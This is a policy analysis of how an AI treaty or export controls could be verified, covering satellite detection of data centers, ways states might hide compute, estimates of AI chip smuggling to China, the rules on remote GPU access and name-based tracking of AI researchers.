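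Totals for each developer are less certain than totals for each site. Epoch AI analyzed how much of the world's compute goes to the leading AI developers, and says it has no great estimate for any of the top five individually. It bases its figure for OpenAI, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, on the total power capacity the company disclosed, and is less sure about Anthropic.

Outsiders also can't see whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one to answer users' requests. The same chips can often do both, so a company could switch between them without changing anything outside the building. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents doesn't show how the chips are being used either. Epoch based the unit on 8-bit performance because it suits training, but it thinks serving users is more likely to involve a simpler number format, in which the chips might compare differently.

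Changes in power use are a better clue, but satellite photographs can't record them. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, the data center's power consumption sometimes rose or fell suddenly by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips started or stopped together. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for such swings, but warn that an operator could probably disguise them at little cost, for example by gradually adding servers to a job.

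## What outside watchers would miss if a project were hidden

Epoch AI finds data centers that somebody has announced, written about or filed a permit for. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often work through opaque holding companies for as long as they can, such as Wildcat LLC, which Meta used. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, still found more than 500 planned sites in the United States. These companies want to avoid attention only for a while, and eventually they need a permit or a grid connection. A state that was breaking an AI treaty could exempt itself from permits, classify the project and choose a building that would be hard to identify by satellite.

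### How small a site satellites can find

The main evidence on whether satellites can identify data centers comes from software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software identified every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

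Cooling equipment probably explains the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small stands out. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. There are also far more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

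Some proposed treaties would set limits far below the size of cluster that satellites can find. The draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would require states to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. That threshold is about one six-hundredth of the size at which Clymer's software became reliable.

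The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state were hiding its work, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip production sets a rough upper limit on what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most chips to an owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, the limit would be two-thirds the size of Colossus 2.

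### What a hidden site might still reveal

A state could avoid a single conspicuous site by spreading a training run over many small ones that exchange results across a network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each data center would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for Clymer's software to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a 30 percent increase in cost would deter a state.

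MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of training on even smaller clusters, which exposed a loophole in the institute's draft treaty. A violator could have gathered thousands of chips in clusters just under the registration limit. MIRI now proposes also limiting the memory of each unregistered cluster, which would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many clusters. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and any technician might report the project. MIRI thinks such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. However, the simulator extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and two of the safeguards, a register of existing chips and inspections at short notice, would need a treaty. Without one, outsiders could look for missing chips in trade records or hope to hear from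 a technician.

Putting a data center in an existing industrial building avoids most of the construction work that makes a new one easy to notice. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider this an easier way to hide than going underground or underwater, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and the staff would not attract attention. The building would still draw power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Utilities hold the records of how much electricity each customer uses. A government can demand those records at home, but to get them from a rival it would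 need cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage.

Outsiders can buy thermal images instead. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says these images will show investors when a data center starts operating. Those investors already know where the data center is, but someone searching an industrial district for an unknown one would have to distinguish it from many other warm roofs. Blast furnaces and cement kilns also give off a lot of heat, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu hopes to monitor them too.

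In 2024 Wasil and colleagues called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. But a thermal camera measures surface temperatures and cannot image what is beneath rock. Their own list of evasion techniques includes building underground and releasing the heat into a large body of water.

A state could pass off the excavation for an underground site as mining or civil engineering, and Teague and colleagues think such a site would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one. The site would still have to release heat, so satellite images might show vents. They might also show more traffic than a mine of that size should need. Anyone can buy these images, but as with China's missile tunnels, they would not show what was inside. States can also use sensors that detect ground vibrations, but Koopmanschap and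 Barten expect that a determined operator could suppress those signals.

### Heat in the sea

Researchers have studied underwater sites in the most detail, though real ones are still small. A partly submerged data center off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Teague and colleagues calculated whether anyone would notice a seabed data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts.

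They found that in most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat so thinly that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm water such as a lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to detect. Sharper satellites don't solve the problem. SatVu's latest camera lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. The satellites that have those channels take much coarser pictures.

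Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers. A coastal state controls the sea out to 22 kilometers, so in practice a navy would have to place the microphones covertly or a treaty would have to allow them. Even then, a hum they detected might come from a wind farm or pumping station.

Construction would leave better evidence. The site would need a power cable from shore, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one that large. Researchers and journalists can obtain the positions these ships broadcast, as well as satellite radar data that can reveal a ship with its transmitter off. Repairs might also bring ships back regularly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips on land, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs need someone on site. Teague and colleagues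 conclude that a violator would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised building.

They also warn that nobody may be watching for a cable laid before a treaty takes effect. Satellite archives partly make up for this. If a site came under suspicion years later, analysts could use older images to work out when construction began, as they did at the Yumen silo field.

None of these studies involved searching for a real site that somebody had tried to hide. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which one team works out how to hide a data center and another works out how to find it. The 2026 work on underwater sites and dispersed training consists of calculations and simulations, which can help rule out methods but can't show how often a search would succeed.

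### Three schemes for verifying an AI treaty

Proposals for verifying an AI treaty differ on how much to rely on observation from outside.

| Scheme | Satellite and infrared images | Open-source information | Inspections | Feasibility, according to its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | The first of ten methods, with high hopes for infrared | Not a separate method | Thorough, but the host must consent | Remote methods are a good start, but weak against concerted concealment |
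| Scher and Thiergart | Useful, but less reliable than tracking chips | No role in the two main approaches to locating chips | Could begin immediately and often replace missing technology | Likely feasible even soon, given strong political will and access |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) | A supplement | A supplement | Included, alongside devices that monitor chips | Achievable eventually, after substantial research |

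Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because there are fewer places to watch. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to attract attention. Most of the power those data centers used in 2024 went to uses other than AI. Some run classified government networks, so their owners would resist inspection. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction too.

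*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and open-source information are only "less robust" supplements. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had questioned the value of satellite images the year before. The paper makes national intelligence a full layer despite calling its effectiveness unclear, so Heim and his co-authors evidently do not expect public information to replace spying.

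Koopmanschap and Barten compared these three proposals with five others and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. The two tasks are connected because, if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began.

Some chips would probably escape that search. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the future of AI, wrote *Plan A* to accompany a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group estimated that if China began preparing a year ahead, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic,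 saying that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly in giant data centers and the rest through customer records. But the scenario involves far more chips than exist today, and the median estimate of what China could divert is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

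### Why most alarms would be false

A secret project that left no unambiguous evidence might still leave ambiguous evidence, but so would many innocent buildings. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 candidate sites, of which 1 percent are undeclared AI data centers. Their method flags 80 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the others. It will then flag 8 of the 10 real sites and about 50 of the 990 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is real is

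(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

The method is reasonably good, but innocent sites are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than discoveries.

A second, independent method of the same quality would flag, on average, 6.4 of the 8 real sites and only about 2.5 of the 50 false alarms. A site flagged by both methods therefore has about a 72 percent chance of being real. But analysts who insist on two flags will miss 36 percent of the hidden data centers, instead of 20 percent.

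The answer also depends on how likely a candidate is to be real before any flags are counted, which nobody knows. If only one candidate in 1,000 is real, a candidate with one flag has a less than 2 percent chance of being real, and one with two flags has about a 20 percent chance. A site's absence from Epoch's database doesn't raise the starting probability much, because the database covers only about half of the world's AI compute.

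A second method helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Customs records and satellite images can both mislead, but a roof that confuses an image analyst has no effect on customs records. Two reports that use the same image are not independent, because whatever misled the first analyst may also mislead the second. For example, other analysts looking at Epoch's picture of the Microsoft site in Wisconsin might also have mistaken its condensers for cooling towers.

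Suppose the second analyst confirms 90 percent of the real sites that the first one flagged, but also half of the false alarms. The chance that a confirmed site is real is then only about 23 percent, up from 14 percent before the second review. If the second report just repeats the first, the chance stays at 14 percent. A new image from another satellite would be better evidence, but if the equipment on the roof is ambiguous, it may be ambiguous in the new image too.

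Oceanographers have run into a similar problem. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes software that looks for internal waves, which travel beneath the sea surface, in satellite radar images. The developers trained it on equal numbers of images with and without waves, but in use the waves were much rarer, and experts spent their time rejecting false alarms. The developers now focus on reducing false alarms, provided the software still finds at least 80 percent of the waves. Missing some is acceptable because the satellite images the same place again 12 days later. A miss would matter more to treaty inspectors, since the missed site might be the one that broke the treaty. Inspectors would also need to know how often Clymer's software, which has a perfect detection rate above 10 megawatts, flags ordinary buildings by mistake, because that affects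 what share of the flagged buildings is worth a visit.

### Choosing sites for inspectors

If inspectors were limited to 18 inspections a year, as under New START, they would need more than three years to visit every site that the first method flagged in the example, but only about six months to visit the nine or so that both methods flagged.

Outside analysts could shorten the list of suspect sites considerably. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors already rely on tips from intelligence agencies, and that they investigate suspect sites much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that makes such visits politically easier. A research group could similarly use images, ship movements or trade records to suggest an AI site for inspection, and it could publish its evidence.

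Outside monitoring could rarely settle what was inside a suspected building. For that, somebody usually has to go in and look at the chips, or an insider has to describe them. If the state refuses entry, suspicion will grow, but the refusal is weak evidence because the state may be protecting some other secret. Outsiders should be especially careful then not to present a suspected site as a confirmed one, since another government might use the claim to justify force. They should also list the images and documents they relied on, so that inspectors who receive two reports about the same building can tell whether both rest on the same evidence.

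## Tracing AI chips through trade records and reporting

Accounts, customs forms and contracts record parts of the route that chips take from the factory to a data center. Analysts who can't find a hidden data center can therefore look for chips that left a factory but never arrived where the buyer said they would. Most of this work so far concerns the diversion of chips to China.

### From factory to rack

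AI chips first appear in public records in their makers' accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the institute estimates the number of AI chips of each type sold, using earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. These sources are good for estimating worldwide totals but contain much less information about where the chips went.

Analysts can use customs records to trace AI chips, starting with Taiwan. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through there for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell then build the chips into servers, often in another country, so adding up every country's imports would count some chips twice. Customs codes also group AI servers with ordinary computers. *Trade in AI-Related Products* deals with this by using a language model to sort the detailed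 US codes, and finds that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025.

In October 2026 Epoch released a database of AI chip imports that combines customs records with domestic production figures. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but relied more on less powerful ones. Customs forms show only declared destinations, so a server declared for Malaysia and then smuggled to China is still recorded as being in Malaysia.

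Company registries can show who the buyer is. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) used them to trace Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 it changed its name, and a British Virgin Islands company took over all its shares. By November 2023 a Singaporean businessman's company owned the shares. Megaspeed's total assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion.

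Registries show legal ownership, which may differ from control. Alice Huang was no longer listed as a Megaspeed director by November 2023, yet Singapore's government later identified her as having been chief executive, chairperson and one of the people who controlled the company. (Registries in China have also become harder to consult from abroad.)

Further along the supply chain, resellers advertise chips publicly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies openly offering restricted Nvidia chips on their websites and in catalogues, including one that said it got them from Malaysia and could ship them to Russia. Universities and other public buyers sometimes publish tenders that name the servers they want. Neither advertisements nor tenders prove that anyone delivered a chip, and several brokers may advertise the same stock. Court filings usually give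 more specific quantities and dates, but they appear long after the shipments and contain allegations that the defendants may dispute.

### When the two ends don't match

An international shipment should appear in official statistics twice, as one country's export and another's import. Juniewicz compared the two sets of figures in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

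The direction of the gap fits smuggling. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The exporter has more reason to lie, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 for shipments of AI chips of US origin. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had falsely declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another case, in which servers were declared as "electric components". A server declared that way does not appear in the exporting country's server statistics.

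But honest traders can produce the same gap. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporters report the destination they know about. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, and the distributor resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia that Malaysia recorded as an export to Hong Kong. Countries also classify the same goods differently. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade in three AI-related categories in July 2025, but the United States put most of it in one category, and Taiwan put more in each of the other two.

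Freight, insurance and goods still at sea in December also cause differences, though rarely a sixfold one. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. An analyst could test these explanations by adding up trade under neighboring customs codes, checking Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong, and working out the price per server, since an AI server costs many times more than an ordinary one. Until someone rules them out, the figures are only "consistent with" smuggling, the phrase Juniewicz uses in the title.

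A second kind of gap is between what a company bought and what it could have installed. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives the example of OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. Analysts could look for a site that size in satellite images. The servers could innocently be sitting in a warehouse or waiting for a building, but this becomes less believable as time passes because AI chips lose value quickly.

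### Epoch's smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate the total from cases like these. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimates the flow separately at each end. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result, producing a range of answers.

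The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of that. Epoch then makes two corrections that pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, or involve chips that never reached China. Other smuggling never comes to light. In outline, the calculation is

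Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For the first correction, Epoch assumes that reports are 80 percent accurate, with a 90 percent interval of 61 to 94 percent, and adds a separate range for each big case. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. For the second, it assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25 percent of smuggling, with an interval of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the upper end as 60). Epoch chose the 25 percent figure partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, about 33 percent.

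A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that analogy. Using the middle of Epoch's range for each of the two big cases and counting the small ones in full gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Taking 80 percent of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000, compared with the full simulation's median of 530,000 for diversion. A detection rate of 80 percent would lower the rough answer to 190,000, and one of 10 percent would raise it to 1.5 million. Those two results span nearly all of Epoch's interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

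The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, instead of using a detection rate. The evidence comes from news reporting. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range, 20 to 200, for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumes that a vendor usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, then scales up the result to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

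Epoch combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

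The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, and a high draw from one is often offset by a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two estimates err independently, but they share some evidence. Five small cases appear on both lists, and the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale in China in 2025 may include some that Super Micro's employees allegedly diverted. The resale method could also count chips twice if vendors sell to each other. The two medians are fairly close, but they could easily have agreed by chance because the intervals are so wide.

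### The 2025 estimate from CNAS

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), drew on stories from six news outlets, which described single orders worth $120 million and $103 million, and on Singapore's arrest of three people suspected of diverting $390 million worth of servers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, used the CNAS figure to project the total through 2025, in work related to its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses, as Epoch lists them.

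| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch's headline estimate is nearly five times CNAS's, mainly because it also covers 2025, when smuggling increased. That April, US restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, increased demand for smuggled chips. Epoch also measured computing power in H100 equivalents, whereas CNAS counted chips. By 2025 many of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's Blackwell models, each equivalent to more than one H100. For 2024 alone, the chip counts differ by only about a quarter, but the gap in computing power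 is wider because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

The three estimates are less independent than they appear in the table, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch modeled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

SemiAnalysis has since reported, from its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At 1,740 watts per chip, including overheads, that would be about 860,000 chips, nearly twice Epoch's count of 466,000 through 2025. The comparison is loose because SemiAnalysis may be counting later shipments or measuring power differently.

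### Three investigations

Reporters at the *New York Times* and Bloomberg investigated Megaspeed in late 2025. *Times* reporters visited its Singapore office, found two employees there, and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, since 2023. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in 2025 at the US government's request and located about 86,000 of the chips.

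The 50,000 missing chips are the best-known evidence against Megaspeed, but Nvidia now says it found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. It hasn't said how many chips those warehouses held. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia sold the chips and has an interest in finding them, so an outside count would be more convincing. Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired lawyers for an internal investigation.

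These reports have not led to a conviction. Singapore had begun investigating in February 2025, before they appeared. It questioned Alice Huang, held her passport and suspected she had given inaccurate information about her role, but concluded it had too little evidence that she had committed a crime. In the US, the Justice Department took over an inquiry from the Commerce Department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, stepped down in November 2026 after reports of a relationship between them, and had returned by early December. US officials reportedly believed she was a Chinese spy, but the attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, and Beijing called the allegations unsubstantiated.

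In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months, almost $400 million of it through one seller. Super Micro's servers came up repeatedly in the report. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company and others over $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 and alleges that intermediaries diverted most of the rest. The newspaper should not be credited with the prosecution, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary company long before the indictment became public. The two accounts are useful to an outside analyst because the indictment describes chips leaving the supply chain and the newspaper describes chips on sale in China.

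The third investigation began with loan documents. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips in Qingyang. The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The distributor borrowed $30 million from a Beijing bank, using the servers and the rental contract as security, so the deal left a record that a cash purchase might not have.

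The rent was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350 percent above the US rate. This suggests the hardware was scarce. But the documents don't show how the drinks company got the servers, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had a US export license. Moonshot said the documents were inaccurate and that it had no relationship with the owner. Nvidia said the firms were not its customers, and Super Micro said it did no business with them. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, so investigators have good reason to save copies before they contact anyone.

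These firms' answers could be true even if chips are being smuggled, because a chip can be resold several times after its maker sells it. For years Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but that became hard to defend after the Super Micro indictment.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China. Megaspeed put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, whose engineers could use them over the internet. In such a case, the export declaration is true, the import record matches it, and an inspector would find every chip in place, so tracking shipments does not detect the Chinese use. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes this compute, and a database of imports counts it as the host country's.

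Renting the chips was also generally legal. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that US rules already required a license to send the chips to an overseas company with a Chinese parent (BIS, 2026). The rules did not stop a company from another country from buying the chips and renting them to Chinese companies, which Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, called a loophole. Renting could come close to owning. Alibaba, for example, reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

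The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets the rental of AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for shipments anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers that take on such customers after the chips arrive. Centers that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." A separate provision requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to qualifying buyers with US headquarters or a US parent.

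"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than a tenth of the smallest data center that Clymer's satellite software reliably detected. The rule adds linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of them.

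The rule makes more of this trade illegal but not much easier to see. Cloud companies rarely publish lists of their customers, and the Commerce Department generally keeps license applications confidential. A Chinese customer could rent through a shell company, and the exporter's liability depends on what it knew. Outsiders looking for violations will have to rely on company registries, loan documents and people who have seen the contracts. Outsiders learned of one early effect from such people. Moonshot dropped a plan to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

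## Tracking AI researchers by name

Some AI research needs so few chips that neither satellites nor customs records could reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The people who can do such work are easier to count. Scher thinks there are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of them, and many publish under their own names. Analysts use those names to work out where researchers trained, where they work now and which countries are gaining or losing them.

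### From author lists to national totals

An analyst starts with a set of papers, such as everything a leading conference accepted in one year, or the reports a company has published about its models. The analyst then matches each author's name to a person and reconstructs that person's education and jobs from CVs, personal websites, LinkedIn profiles or a catalogue of publications. If someone took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in Pittsburgh and now works in Seattle, the analyst records a move from China to the United States. Adding up these moves gives the flow of researchers between countries.

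MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute, tracked authors by name at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. For *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), it picked out 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, looked up a random 69 of them, and estimated that a quarter of the conference's 3,824 authors were Chinese-born. It also estimated that 78 percent of the Chinese-born authors who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed at American institutions, but this was based on only 14 people and had a margin of error of 22 percentage points.

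The Global AI Talent Tracker followed in 2020 and sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference. It used the country of an author's first degree as a rough proxy for origin, so somebody who moved from Shanghai to California at 17 would count as American. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) did the same for 2022, and The Economist later applied the method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference.

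| NeurIPS conference | First degree in China | Working at US institutions | Working at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | About 50% | 32% | 37% |

Part of this shift may reflect who chooses to publish. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work for secretive companies. The choice of sample also makes a large difference. About 35 percent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, but only 15 percent of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese institution. (The GPT-5 list includes designers and marketing staff.)

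*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The growth in China's share therefore seems to come mainly from young researchers who never left China, rather than from established ones returning.

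### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. They collected the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that gives each researcher an ID and records the institutions on their publications. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China could now train leading AI researchers without American help, and that many who did train in the United States took their skills home.

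In June 2026 the two published an update through the Hoover Institution at Stanford, adding two more papers and bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers, a share that had barely changed, and 80 had American ties. The proportion with no known affiliation grew from about a tenth to nearly a quarter. The median number of citations per author rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's papers.

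The 2025 study lists the authors' American institutions, and some entries look like mistakes. Boston Children's Hospital and Health First, a hospital group in Florida, appear as current affiliations. The list also includes Pfizer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. Some AI researchers work in medicine, but someone building language models in Hangzhou is unlikely to have a post at a children's hospital in Boston. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, while published biographies place his education and career in China. OpenAlex probably merged the records of people who share a name.

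Mergers like these give DeepSeek's authors foreign ties they never had, so the true share whose careers were entirely in China could be higher than the study reports. However, someone who took a master's degree in Boston but published nothing there would appear never to have left China. The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree, whereas Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for several of them. Both could be right, since a visiting student can list an American university as their affiliation on a paper without earning a degree there.

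### Shared names and missing people

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, measured how often two databases misidentify researchers. They selected 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe who had published in leading journals, used a language model to help identify each researcher's papers, and compared the results with the databases. In Clarivate's commercial database, 40 IDs each covered more than one of the Chinese researchers, compared with 5 for the Americans. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese researchers had several IDs and 72 had none.

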